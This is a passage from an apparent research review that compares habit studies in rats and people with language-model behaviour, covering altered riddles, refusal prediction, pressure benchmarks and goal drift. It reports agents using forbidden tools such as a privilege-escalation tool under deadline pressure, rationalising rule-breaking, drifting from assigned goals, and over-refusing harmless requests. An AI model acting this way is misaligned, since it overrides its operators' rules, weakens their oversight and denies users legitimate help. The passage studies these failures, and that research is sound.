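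Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a smaller drop and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost none, so reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Telling Qwen3-32B to trust the problem as written helped only a little. Three versions of this hint raised its score on the altered competition problems from 33% to between 38% and 45%, compared with 75% on the original problems. Cutting its reasoning short after 2,000 tokens raised its score on the altered problems to 54% but reduced its score on the original problems to 31%.

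A model's answer can also contradict its own reasoning. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. Its reasoning concluded that this was correct, but its answer began with "No" before it corrected itself. They suspect the model has a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple arithmetic questions of this kind. Its reasoning had the sum right, so this error too came from a disposition rather than a lack of ability.

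It is much less clear that these dispositions come from pretraining. The models that Jang and colleagues label "base" are chat models without extended reasoning, not base models in the usual sense. Reinforcement learning on thousands of standard mathematics problems could easily have taught Qwen3-32B to turn an odd problem into a standard one. The tendency to repeat memorised riddles is more likely to come from pretraining, since most of that text probably came from the internet. But to show that the models are falling back on pretrained behaviour, researchers would have to give the altered riddles to the underlying base models and find the same mistakes, which neither study did.

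Reasoning has closed much of the gap on rare tasks, where the hard part is working through the steps. But it made some of the 2025 models worse on altered versions of familiar problems. Much stronger reasoning models have appeared since. The 2026 riddle experiment doesn't show whether they still have this problem, because it tested models with reasoning turned off.

### A new box can weaken a rat's habit

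Psychologists have studied how rats behave in new settings by training them in one box and testing them in another with a different smell, floor or wall pattern. *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference* (Steinfeld, 2019) describes an experiment that Thrailkill and Bouton published in 2015. They gave rats either moderate or extensive practice at pressing a lever for food. They then made half of each group averse to the food and tested all the rats, without food, both in the training box and in a neutral box where the rats had spent time but never pressed a lever.

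All the rats pressed less in the neutral box. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the moderately trained rats, and the difference between those with and without the aversion was the same in both boxes. Thrailkill and Bouton took this difference to be the goal-directed part of the behaviour, which had carried over fully to the neutral box. They took the pressing that remained despite the aversion to be the habitual part, which had weakened.

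Steinfeld and Bouton then asked whether a habit could turn back into goal-directed behaviour. Their rats had three training sessions in box A, too few to form a habit, and then twelve in box B. After devaluing the food in every box, the researchers tested all the rats in box B, half also in box A, and the other half in a neutral box C. Devaluation clearly reduced pressing in box A (p = 0.019) and box C (p = 0.014), but not clearly in box B (p = 0.094). Leaving the box where the habit had formed seemed to be enough to restore goal-directed behaviour, even if the rats didn't return to the box where they had first learned to press.

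The evidence is weaker than those three p-values make it look. The direct test for a difference between the boxes wasn't significant, and an effect that is significant in one box but not in another may still be about the same size in both. An earlier experiment with 15 rats had the same problem. *Stimulus control of habits* warns more generally that calling behaviour a habit because devaluation showed no effect treats a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none.

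The results aren't entirely consistent either. Thrailkill and Bouton's extensively trained rats pressed less in the neutral box but didn't become sensitive to devaluation there. In another of Steinfeld's experiments, rats with about as much practice became sensitive to it in a new box, but only for the first session.

Other findings do support the idea that habits can be reversed. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) describes rats whose habit became goal-directed again after an unexpected meal of a different food just before the test. But a change of setting can have the opposite effect. *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats* reports that rats behaved more habitually in a box where they had eaten junk food, even though they had learned to press the levers somewhere else. So what the rat has learned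 about the new setting also matters.

### Can the analogy be repaired?

If we treat pretraining as the source of a model's habits and post-training as the source of its goals, the rat experiments predict that in a new setting the model's pretrained tendencies should weaken and its trained goal should take over. In the cat poem, however, the model fell back on a pretrained tendency.

Bouton explains the rat results by comparing habits with extinction, in which a rat gradually stops pressing a lever that no longer produces food. If the rat then moves to another box, it often starts pressing again, even if it has never been rewarded there. Extinction therefore suppresses the earlier learning without erasing it, and does so mainly in the place where it happened. Bouton argues that habits are similar because the rat learns them second, after learning to press for the food, and whatever it learns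 second depends more on the setting.

A language model learns to continue documents before it learns to behave as an assistant. If the same rule applies, a setting unlike post-training should weaken the assistant's behaviour and bring back the pretrained behaviour, as in the cat poem. Here, post-training corresponds to the rat's habit training, and text without the chat format corresponds to the new box. The rule also fits the experiment by Luo and colleagues, who tested a model in the same format as its fine-tuning and found that it didn't return to its old language.

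This repair has some support that is independent of the comparison with AI. Steinfeld describes experiments by Nelson in which animals learned two opposite meanings for the same signal, one after the other. A change of setting weakened the second meaning more, whichever meaning came second. The rule therefore depends on the order of learning, not on whether the behaviour is a habit.

For the same reason, however, the repaired analogy no longer relies on the theory of habit. Its prediction would be the same if post-training had made the model thoroughly goal-directed, since the model would still have learned the goal-directed behaviour second. The analogy takes from the rat experiments only a rule about how new learning interferes with old learning.

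The order of training may not explain why models fall back on pretrained behaviour either. Pretraining covers a far wider variety of settings than post-training, which consists largely of conversations. Behaviour learned in many settings might carry over better to new ones, regardless of when it was learned. This explanation doesn't apply to the rats, which learned each behaviour in a single box.

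The coin toss and the anthrax list are also hard to explain with this rule, because preferences from post-training carried over to settings that post-training hadn't covered. These cases don't refute the rule, which is only that later learning depends more on its setting. But the rule then needs some way to predict which preferences will carry over. Bouton suggests that a rat's context could include the time, its hunger, stress, drugs and its other behaviour. If we can decide after each result whether a model's context was the chat format, the topic or the speaker, the rule can explain almost any result.

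The altered riddles fit the original theory of habit better. A rat in its training box keeps pressing the lever for food it no longer wants because all the cues that trigger pressing are still there. An altered riddle likewise keeps nearly all of the familiar wording, so the model gives the old answer. Habit can explain this mistake whether the model memorised the riddle in pretraining or post-training, so the mistake need not mean that the model has returned to its pretrained default.

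Researchers could test the rule about order by copying the design of the rat experiments. They would train a small model on one behaviour in one format, then on a conflicting behaviour in a second format with the same amount of text, and test it in a third. If order matters, the first behaviour should return in the third format, and reversing the order of training should reverse the result. If the variety of formats matters more, teaching the second behaviour in many formats should be enough to make it carry over to the third.

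## Time pressure and limited deliberation

If habit is quick and planning is slow, hurrying an agent should bring out its habits. Psychologists have used time pressure to find human habits that slower tests had missed.

### Old responses in hurried people

In a 2019 experiment that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe, people learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols. After the participants had practised for four days and 4,000 trials, the researchers swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, participants learned the new arrangement in about 44 trials. They needed about 40 with another set of symbols they had barely practised, so by this measure they had formed no habit.

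The researchers then controlled how long participants had to prepare. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared at some point in the 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 0.3 seconds to prepare, participants could only guess. Between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the old key for a swapped symbol, and with more time they mostly pressed the new one. After minimal practice, old responses did not rise between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds.

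The researchers explained this as a race. The old response becomes ready at a random time T1. The new response becomes ready at T2, which is usually later, and replaces the old one. Leaving out guesses, the chance of an old response at time t is

P(old) = P(T1 < t) × P(T2 > t)

As an invented example, suppose both times are normally distributed, with T1 averaging 0.40 seconds (standard deviation 0.05) and T2 averaging 0.60 seconds (standard deviation 0.10).

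| Time to prepare | Old response ready | New response not ready | Old response made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 s | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| 0.50 s | 98% | 84% | 82% |
| 0.60 s | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.80 s | 100% | 2% | 2% |

A second group practised for 20 days and pressed the old key even more often when hurried. Their habit may have become faster without becoming harder to override. If practice lowers the average of T1 to 0.35 seconds and changes nothing else, old responses at 0.40 seconds rise from 49% to 82%, because the old response has longer to appear before the new one replaces it. The researchers found that this change in speed could explain most of the difference between the groups. In this account the planner finishes too late, whereas in Keramati and colleagues' theory the agent decides whether planning is worth the time.

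It is less clear that time pressure brings out habits as the devaluation test defines them. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same six days of training. Participants helped a character called Sam contact four organisations, by phone or bicycle, so Sam could meet people or see nature. One group then had to swap the responses for two organisations. The other group learned that Sam was bored with one of the outcomes, and had to stop responding to the organisations that led to it.

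In the first group, participants gave the old response 28 percentage points less often when they had more than 1.1 seconds to prepare than when they had less than 0.5. In the second group, responses for the unwanted outcome didn't become rarer with more time, and may have become slightly more common. Hurried participants also responded less for the outcome that Sam still wanted, which could have hidden a habit. Rafei and colleagues corrected for this with an index that runs from 0 (full adjustment to the change) to 1 (no adjustment). This index fell with more time in both groups, but by only about 0.06 after devaluation, compared with 0.41 after the swap.

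The difference may arise partly because holding back a response is easier than replacing it. Some participants had also forgotten which organisation led to which outcome, and those who remembered less tended to make more errors. So there is good evidence that time pressure brings out an old link between a cue and a response, but much weaker evidence that it makes people ignore what their actions achieve.

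People also keep some control over their habits when they have to hurry. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, participants had to respond within 0.6 seconds. At least half of them still seemed to adjust how much a practised sequence influenced their choices, depending on whether it served their current goal.

### What counts as hurrying a model?

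A language model runs text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so a user saying that something is urgent doesn't reduce the computation per token. Like any other sentence in the prompt, a statement of urgency can change what the model writes, including how much it reasons before answering.

"Time pressure" can mean two things for a model. Researchers can turn off its written reasoning or cut it short, which reduces the computation before the answer and roughly corresponds to giving a person less time to prepare. Or they can announce a deadline in the prompt, which is more like telling a person that someone is waiting for the answer. Feeling under pressure doesn't necessarily make people rely more on habit. *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* reports that acute stress didn't have this effect in a test that set a trained response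 against a goal.

Even cutting a model's reasoning only loosely matches the human experiments. A person with 0.3 seconds barely has time to recognise the symbol, but a model that answers without written reasoning has already processed the whole prompt through every layer. The idea of a race between old and new responses also predicts the wrong result in at least one case. Jang and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B did better on their altered problems when they cut its reasoning short.

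### Refusals that begin before the reasoning

Developers often hope that written reasoning will help a model follow its safety rules, because it gives the model a chance to notice that a request is harmful. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this on four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They used 2,500 harmful requests, many of them disguised to get around safety training, and several thousand harmless requests that looked suspicious.

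They first trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would eventually refuse, using the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of request. A classifier that saw only the text of that first token did little better than chance. Refusal also became much easier to predict from the internal state near the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning began.

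A predictable decision isn't necessarily one that the model has already made. If a request is obviously harmful, an observer could predict a refusal even from someone who was going to think it over carefully. Ri and colleagues therefore also cut the reasoning off at different points and had the model write several final answers from each. They measured how much the answers varied with

4 × q × (1 − q)

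where q is the share of answers that refused. This is 1 if the answers split evenly and 0 if they all agree. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, about the value for a model that gives the same decision 95% of the time.

They also compared the models with reasoning on and off, generating 32 answers to each request in each condition. The majority decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Reasoning changed the rest, but it did not make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models complied more with both kinds when they reasoned, and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, refused more of both.

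The model switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance in 15% to 34% of the reasoning texts. Most of these switches had no detectable effect on the answer, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of the possible answers already agreed. When a switch did have an effect, it nearly always changed the answer in the direction the text suggested.

A response that a cue triggers before any visible deliberation closely resembles a habit. If it is one, it probably comes from post-training, which teaches models to refuse. Errors on harmless requests also fit this description. GPT-OSS-20B refused 45% of the harmless requests, perhaps because they contained wording that usually signals harm.

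However, psychologists don't define a habit by its speed. A model might make a quick but entirely goal-directed judgement, while it reads the prompt, about whether answering would cause harm. To test whether a refusal is a habit, researchers would have to change the consequences of answering but keep the request the same. For example, they could train a model on documents explaining that some once-dangerous information had become harmless, much as Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about graders. If the model accepted this but still refused to give the information, its refusal would be a habit by the usual test.

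If refusal is a trained habit, limiting a model's deliberation may bring out its post-trained behaviour rather than its pretrained default. Three of the models refused harmful requests more often when reasoning was turned off. The results give little support to the worry that deliberation leads models to reconsider their goals, because reasoning also made these models more willing to answer harmless requests. Ri and colleagues don't know whether the early signal arises in pretraining or later, so some of what sets off a refusal could still come from the base model.

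### Does more reasoning ever help?

Unlike the other models in these experiments, GPT-OSS-20B complied with fewer harmful requests the longer it reasoned. Reasoning may have helped it apply its rules, but the model also refused more harmless requests, so it may only have become more cautious in general.

The content of a model's reasoning can matter more than its length. In one test, Ri and colleagues started the models' reasoning with a short sentence telling them to think about safety first.

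| Model | Complies with harmful requests | With the safety sentence | Refuses harmless requests | With the safety sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 68% | 6% | 14% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 71% | 31% | 21% | 49% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47% | 32% | 39% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27% | 23% | 45% | 49% |

The sentence made every model safer on harmful requests and less useful on harmless ones. Phi-4-Reasoning's refusals of harmless requests rose by 33 percentage points, about twice as much as its refusals of harmful ones. So the models refused more often but didn't get better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Training models on examples of reasoning about safety usually led to a similar trade-off, although some methods made GPT-OSS-20B much more compliant instead.

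These results may not apply to harder decisions. Ri and colleagues cite two studies of ordinary reasoning problems in which researchers could often predict a model's final answer from its internal state before it had reasoned, but much less reliably when the problems were hard. Reasoning might likewise affect the decision more when a request requires the model to weigh several rules. Much larger models might also use their reasoning differently.

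### Telling an agent that time is short

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 979 invented workplace scenarios, under pressures that include announced deadlines. The agent has a safe tool and a harmful one, both designed to complete its task. Its instructions forbid the harmful tool and explain what damage it would do. But the safe tool always fails, with a message attributing the fault to another system. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

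If the agent doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to twelve messages that gradually increase the pressure and come from increasingly senior people. Each scenario has six versions, which concern time, money, scarce resources, threats to replace the agent, offers of more power, and weaker oversight. The scores below are the share of scenarios in which a model used the forbidden tool. In the last column, that tool had a harmless-sounding name.

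| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2% | 11% | 40% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 12% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 46% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4% | 78% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 79% | 84% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

All six kinds of pressure increased use of the forbidden tool, so the effect isn't specific to time. Even the results for time pressure don't isolate the effect of a deadline, because as the deadline came closer, the messages about time also described worse losses from delay and more frequent checks on progress.

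Some of the increase could come from giving agents more chances to use the forbidden tool. Sehwag and colleagues counted a scenario as a failure if the agent used the tool at any point, and pressure extended the scenario from one round to thirteen. Without pressure, GPT-4o's rate was 4.7%. If it had the same chance of using the tool in each of thirteen independent rounds, the chance that it would do so at least once would be 1 − 0.953¹³, or 47%, which is almost exactly its score under pressure.

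The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the model reached 78%, so repetition alone can't easily explain its behaviour. More than 90% of GPT-4o's uses of the forbidden tool came immediately after a new message, which suggests that the messages had some effect. But a new message also restarts a task the agent has given up on, and GPT-4o gave up often. Sending some agents twelve neutral reminders instead of the pressuring messages would show how much the pressure itself contributes.

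The renaming test is more informative about habits. In one scenario, the researchers renamed the tool from `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` to `enable_direct_log_access_mode`. Its function stayed the same, and the instructions still warned against it by name. Across the scenarios, renaming tools this way raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%. The models that resisted pressure best tended to show the largest increases, so much of their caution seems to depend on alarming words. This fits the suggestion that refusal is partly a trained response to a cue, although a reassuring name could also have made the models doubt that the tool was dangerous.

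Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the failures. When asked directly, the models said in more than 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use the forbidden tool. Baines and colleagues found something similar in the model that could recite a charter but still chose ships that broke it.

### Breaking rules to finish the task

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) created conflicts between rules and tasks in travel planning, web browsing, tool use and a medical scenario. In one test, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using a plane. It searched for trains and found that the fastest would arrive five hours late. It then decided that the urgency justified an exception and booked a flight. Without the urgent wording, an agent in the same position explained that no permitted route was available.

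Under high pressure, GPT-4o followed 55% of rules, down from 71%, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. Breaking rules therefore seems to have helped it finish tasks. But of the five models tested, only GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B succeeded more often under pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 47% of rules, down from 69%, and succeeded less often.

Jiang and Tang conclude that better reasoning speeds up the decline because it helps models justify breaking rules. Their evidence is thin. Under pressure, GPT-4o followed 53% of the rules when it had to check its plan for violations before acting, compared with 55% without the check. The same check slightly improved Qwen3-32B's adherence. GPT-4o also scored how strongly each model, including itself, rationalised its decisions, so those scores may reflect what GPT-4o counts as a good excuse.

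They also tried keeping signs of urgency away from the part of the agent that made the decisions. Under pressure, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's adherence from 47% to 56%, but GPT-4o's by less than two percentage points. Urgent wording is therefore part of the problem for some models, but most of the decline in GPT-4o's adherence has another cause.

A later paper, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, describes the choice as a trade-off. An agent picks the action a with the lowest loss, where

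loss(a) = pressure × P(a fails) + penalty if a breaks a rule

Pressure grows as the work still needed increases relative to the agent's remaining time or resources, and urgent requests multiply it. The agent breaks the rule when

pressure × [P(obeying fails) − P(breaking fails)] > penalty

If obeying is certain to fail and breaking the rule is certain to work, the agent breaks the rule as soon as the pressure exceeds the penalty. If obeying has a 90% chance of failing and breaking the rule has a 10% chance, the pressure has to exceed 1.25 times the penalty.

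This resembles the view that overriding a default carries a penalty, but here the penalty is for breaking a rule, and the agent needn't have a default. Jiang and colleagues describe the equations as conceptual, not as a way to calculate what a particular agent will do. The main results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the same as in the earlier paper, so they don't provide a second test of the idea.

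### People under the same pressures

In *GAIN*, Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) gave people and models the same business dilemmas, in which a company rule conflicted with a business goal. Respondents could follow the rule, make an exception or refer the decision to a superior. The researchers then added one of five reasons for an exception, none of which was a deadline: a strategic benefit, a risk in following the rule, an ethical appeal, an instruction from someone senior, or a personal reward.

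With no added reason, people followed the rule 71.8% of the time. Each of the five reasons reduced this to between 42% and 52%. Instructions from someone senior led to the most exceptions (33%), and personal rewards raised the rate of exceptions from 11% to 20%.

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 followed rules about as often as people did when there was no added reason to break them, but they responded to pressure differently. They almost never made an exception for a personal reward, and they often referred hard decisions to a superior, which GPT-5 did in 31% of cases without pressure and in 54% to 72% with it. Some smaller models made exceptions most of the time even without pressure, but they too made fewer when they stood to gain personally.

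If pressure made models fall back on imitating people, we would expect them to give in to personal rewards more often, as people did. Kawarada and colleagues suggest that post-training discourages self-serving behaviour. If so, that effect holds up quite well under this kind of pressure. The comparison is limited because crowdworkers answering questions aren't the same as the people in pretraining text. Making an exception isn't necessarily a failure either, since the respondents agreed very little about what to do.

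The option to refer a decision upwards might also explain why the GPT models look more cautious here than GPT-4o does in the other two studies. In *PropensityBench*, an agent that obeys the rules can only keep using a broken tool or give up. Adding a supervisor who could approve another method would show whether agents break rules because of pressure or because they have no acceptable way to make progress.

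### Fallback, or pursuing the task too hard?

Most of these lapses don't look like habits. An agent acting from habit would keep using its usual tool after the tool had stopped working, as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever that no longer produces food. The agents that failed in *PropensityBench* instead broke the rule by switching to an action that would complete the task. Llama 3.1 70B tried the safe tool nearly five times on average before switching, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only one and a half times. By this measure, Gemini was less habitual, though retrying a faulty tool can also be sensible.

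Sehwag and colleagues sorted the reasons that models gave for using the forbidden tool and found that the most common was that the task required it. These explanations may not reveal the real cause, but they are consistent with the increase in GPT-4o's success rate. Post-training rewards both completing tasks and following rules, so an agent that gives up one for the other is still pursuing part of its trained goal.

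Pretraining could still contribute. Human writing often describes people cutting corners when a deadline is close, and a model might follow that pattern when it reads urgent messages. None of these studies tested a model that had only been pretrained. Ri and colleagues use "Base" for a finished reasoning model without extra safety measures, and Jiang and Tang use "base model" for an ordinary agent without their changes.

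A proper comparison would give the same scenarios to the underlying base model, with enough sample transcripts for it to act as an agent. Researchers could then check whether pressure moves the finished model's choices closer to the base model's. They would also need to test how the base model responds to pressure. If urgent messages increase both models' use of the forbidden tool by a similar amount, the finished model's reaction to deadlines may come from pretraining, even if the two models behave very differently without time pressure.

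## Long tasks and long conversations

An agent that fixes software may work for thousands of steps, and its instructions end up far back in its context. Simple arithmetic gives two reasons to expect more default behaviour, or at least more mistakes, as the work goes on, but both depend on assumptions that often fail.

### Does a long task exhaust an allowance?

Expected KL divergences add up over the steps of a task. Suppose that at certain decisions the default policy does the wrong thing 90% of the time. An agent that always does the right thing at these decisions diverges from the default by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, each time. If it has a fixed allowance of 20 nats, it can make the right choice in this way about nine times, whether the task contains ten such decisions or a thousand.

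Partial departures from the default take fewer nats. Spreading 20 nats evenly over 1,000 decisions gives each one 0.02 nats, which raises the chance of the right action from 10% to about 16.5%. The agent would then act correctly about 65 more times than the default would, but that is a small share of the decisions, and the share shrinks as the task gets longer.

The bigger problem is that few agents have a fixed limit on total KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues imposed one in their experiment with simulated teachers, but KL control normally subtracts a set amount of reward for each nat of divergence. If each correct decision earns its own reward, the trade-off between reward and divergence is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1.

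Length does matter if the agent gets a single reward at the end, since the penalty grows with the number of decisions and the reward doesn't. Take a task with a reward of 1 that succeeds only if the agent gets every one of these decisions right. With β = 0.1, the best policy again multiplies the default's odds of success by about 22,000:

| Decisions to get right | Default succeeds | Best policy succeeds |
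|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 96% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 18% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 2% |

With β = 0.001, the same collapse would happen at around 434 decisions, and with no penalty it wouldn't happen. The penalty also applies only during training, so it doesn't accumulate when the finished model is used.

The calculation also assumes that the default stays constant throughout the task, but a language model's default depends on the text so far. Once the agent has acted correctly, the record of that action might make another correct action more likely under the default. If one correct action raised the default's probability of the next from 10% to 90%, each further one would use only 0.11 nats, and 20 nats would cover about 170 decisions. A similar effect helped Cohen and colleagues' agents, because a few silent turns made further silence likely.

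Measurements within single answers fit this picture. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) compared a model trained on people's preferences with the model it started from. The two models diverged strongly on the first tokens and much less later, when each was building on the text already written. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found a similar decline in models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, with a slight rise near the end, where a model formats its answer and stops. Individual answers also had scattered peaks of divergence. An agent's task may well have more of these peaks, since every tool result can raise a new decision.

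### When rare lapses become likely

The other argument doesn't involve a default. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a lapse at each step and lapses are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

The chance of at least one lapse in 100 steps is about 10%. The agent is as reliable at the end as at the start, so this isn't drift. The calculation also gives no reason to think that a lapse will look like the base model's behaviour.

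One lapse often makes another more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors when its context contains its own past errors. Keeping only the most recent turns in context helped Gemma 3 12B stay accurate for longer, but this worked only because the task didn't require older information. Prompting models to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem.

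If self-conditioning begins only after the first lapse, the chance of at least one lapse is still 63%, but more lapses follow the first. That 63% can be far too high if the 0.1% rate is an average over whole runs. If lapses come in bursts of ten, for example, a 1,000-step task contains 0.1 bursts on average, and only about 10% of tasks contain any lapse. The same average can therefore come from many runs with one lapse each or from a few runs with many.

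### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Goal drift would require the agent itself to become less faithful to its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for this by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter of trading. The agent received emails and news articles that promoted a competing goal, such as profit, but contained no instruction to change its goal.

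The researchers measured the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal. The drift score was how much lower this share was under pressure than without it, so a fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2. After 30 steps under pressure, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that its assigned goal was its only goal, removed most of the drift.

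A harder test required the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to reducing emissions. Even with the strong prompt, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better and never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of which had a profit phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling stocks they already held than at choosing new ones.

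Arike and colleagues then tested whether distance from the instructions caused the drift. They replaced the whole profit phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance alone explains little of it.

Arike and colleagues also kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with sentences of random characters. The more of these an agent saw, the more it failed to trade properly, and the agents that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected. This suggests the agents were copying patterns from their context. But most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies gibberish also gets the maximum drift score, even if it hasn't adopted another goal.

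The goal that the models lost in these experiments came from their instructions, since nobody had trained them to care about a fund's emissions. Some of the drift may come from dispositions that post-training instilled. While designing the pressure messages, the researchers noticed that the most effective ones appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest. The models also drifted more when their goal was profit, which fits this explanation, although the messages for the two goals differed in other ways too. The experiments didn't include a base model for comparison, so the results aren't evidence that the models fell back on pretrained behaviour.

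### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents' goal was profit, and the pressure was to favour the environment instead. Over 30 steps, all the newer models showed essentially no drift, while GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

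Each newer model then continued the record of one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps, adding another ten. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without extended reasoning generally drifted further after taking over. Models that reasoned first resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The newer models' resistance in the first test therefore depended partly on continuing a clean record.

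Neither a limited allowance running out nor a lapse rate easily explains this. The newer models had taken no steps of their own when they began to drift, so the cause was in the text. It might have been the earlier trades, the agent's stated reasons or the shares left in its portfolio. This result comes from a single transcript, and others might have a weaker or stronger effect.

Some of the measured drift probably came from models misunderstanding the instructions rather than abandoning their goal. In a version with a temporary goal, models often invested new money correctly but kept the old shares. An earlier prompt hadn't made explicit that the budget included existing holdings, and GPT-5-mini recovered fully only after the prompt included this detail.

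Menon and colleagues also tested how each model responded to a history of its own actions. They had it maximise profit for 15 steps, then edited the system prompt to make reducing emissions the goal, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, but Claude usually switched when it could reason first. As in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the behaviour that persisted fitted an old instruction, but here it had built up in the context, without any change to the weights.

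A second environment better tests whether long tasks bring out more general dispositions. Agents had to put insured patients first in an emergency room queue, while critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Both human writing and post-training would presumably favour treating the sickest first, so if agents gradually returned to that disposition, they should have readily abandoned the instruction. But most of the newer models kept to it over 45 steps, and most recovered even after taking over from a GPT-4o mini agent that was drifting from it. Each condition had only five runs, and recovery may have been easier because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund.

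### Steps behind and steps ahead

These experiments vary how much has already happened. A task can also be long in the sense that an action's consequences are many steps away. Psychologists have a theory of how habit and planning combine in such tasks.

Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that people plan a few steps ahead and use habitual values for everything beyond that. The estimated value of an action is then

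rewards expected over the next k steps + cached value of the situation after k steps

This is pure habit when k = 0 and pure planning when k is large enough. Habit and planning both contribute to the same estimate, unlike in theories where one controller overrides the other.

To find out how far people look ahead, the researchers used a game in which two choices in a row led to one of four final places. One of the four held a reward, which stayed there for about five rounds and then moved. Each choice had its usual result 70% of the time and a rare result otherwise. The three strategies recommend different first choices after a rewarded round:

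| Results of the last round's two choices | Plan to the end | Plan one step, then use habit | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, usual | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

A full planner aims for the final place that held the reward. If one rare result led them there last time, the other first choice is more likely to lead there again. Someone who plans only one step ahead aims for the intermediate place they visited last time.

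Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. A mixture of full planning and one-step planning fitted both groups' first choices without a pure-habit component. The hurried group used full planning less. It also relied more on one-step planning after rewarded rounds (p = 0.034), but not detectably more after unrewarded ones.

If language agents work like this, their defaults should matter most for actions whose consequences lie beyond the point where their reasoning stops. Mistakes caused by these defaults could occur at the first step of a long project. They would become rarer as the project neared its end, whereas goal drift should get worse. None of the drift experiments separates the two effects, because the agent's history grew while the decision at each step stayed much the same.

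The cached value is a weak point in the comparison. Keramati and colleagues assume that people have learned from experience roughly how much reward follows from each intermediate place. Pretraining involves no reward, so it supplies no such value. If reinforcement learning supplied one, an agent that stopped planning would fall back on what it learned in post-training.

### The Assistant Axis

In an ordinary conversation there may be no assigned goal to lose, but a model can still drift from the Assistant character that post-training is meant to establish. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure this from a model's internal activity. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same questions as themselves and as 275 characters, from consultants and reviewers to ghosts and pirates. They then calculated

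Assistant Axis = average activity as the Assistant − average activity across the other characters

The result is a direction in the space of the model's internal states, and a response's position along it shows how Assistant-like the model's state is. This direction closely matched the one along which the characters varied most.

Lu and colleagues changed the models' behaviour by adding activity along the axis. When they pushed Qwen away from the Assistant end and told it to act as an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Models pushed further often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

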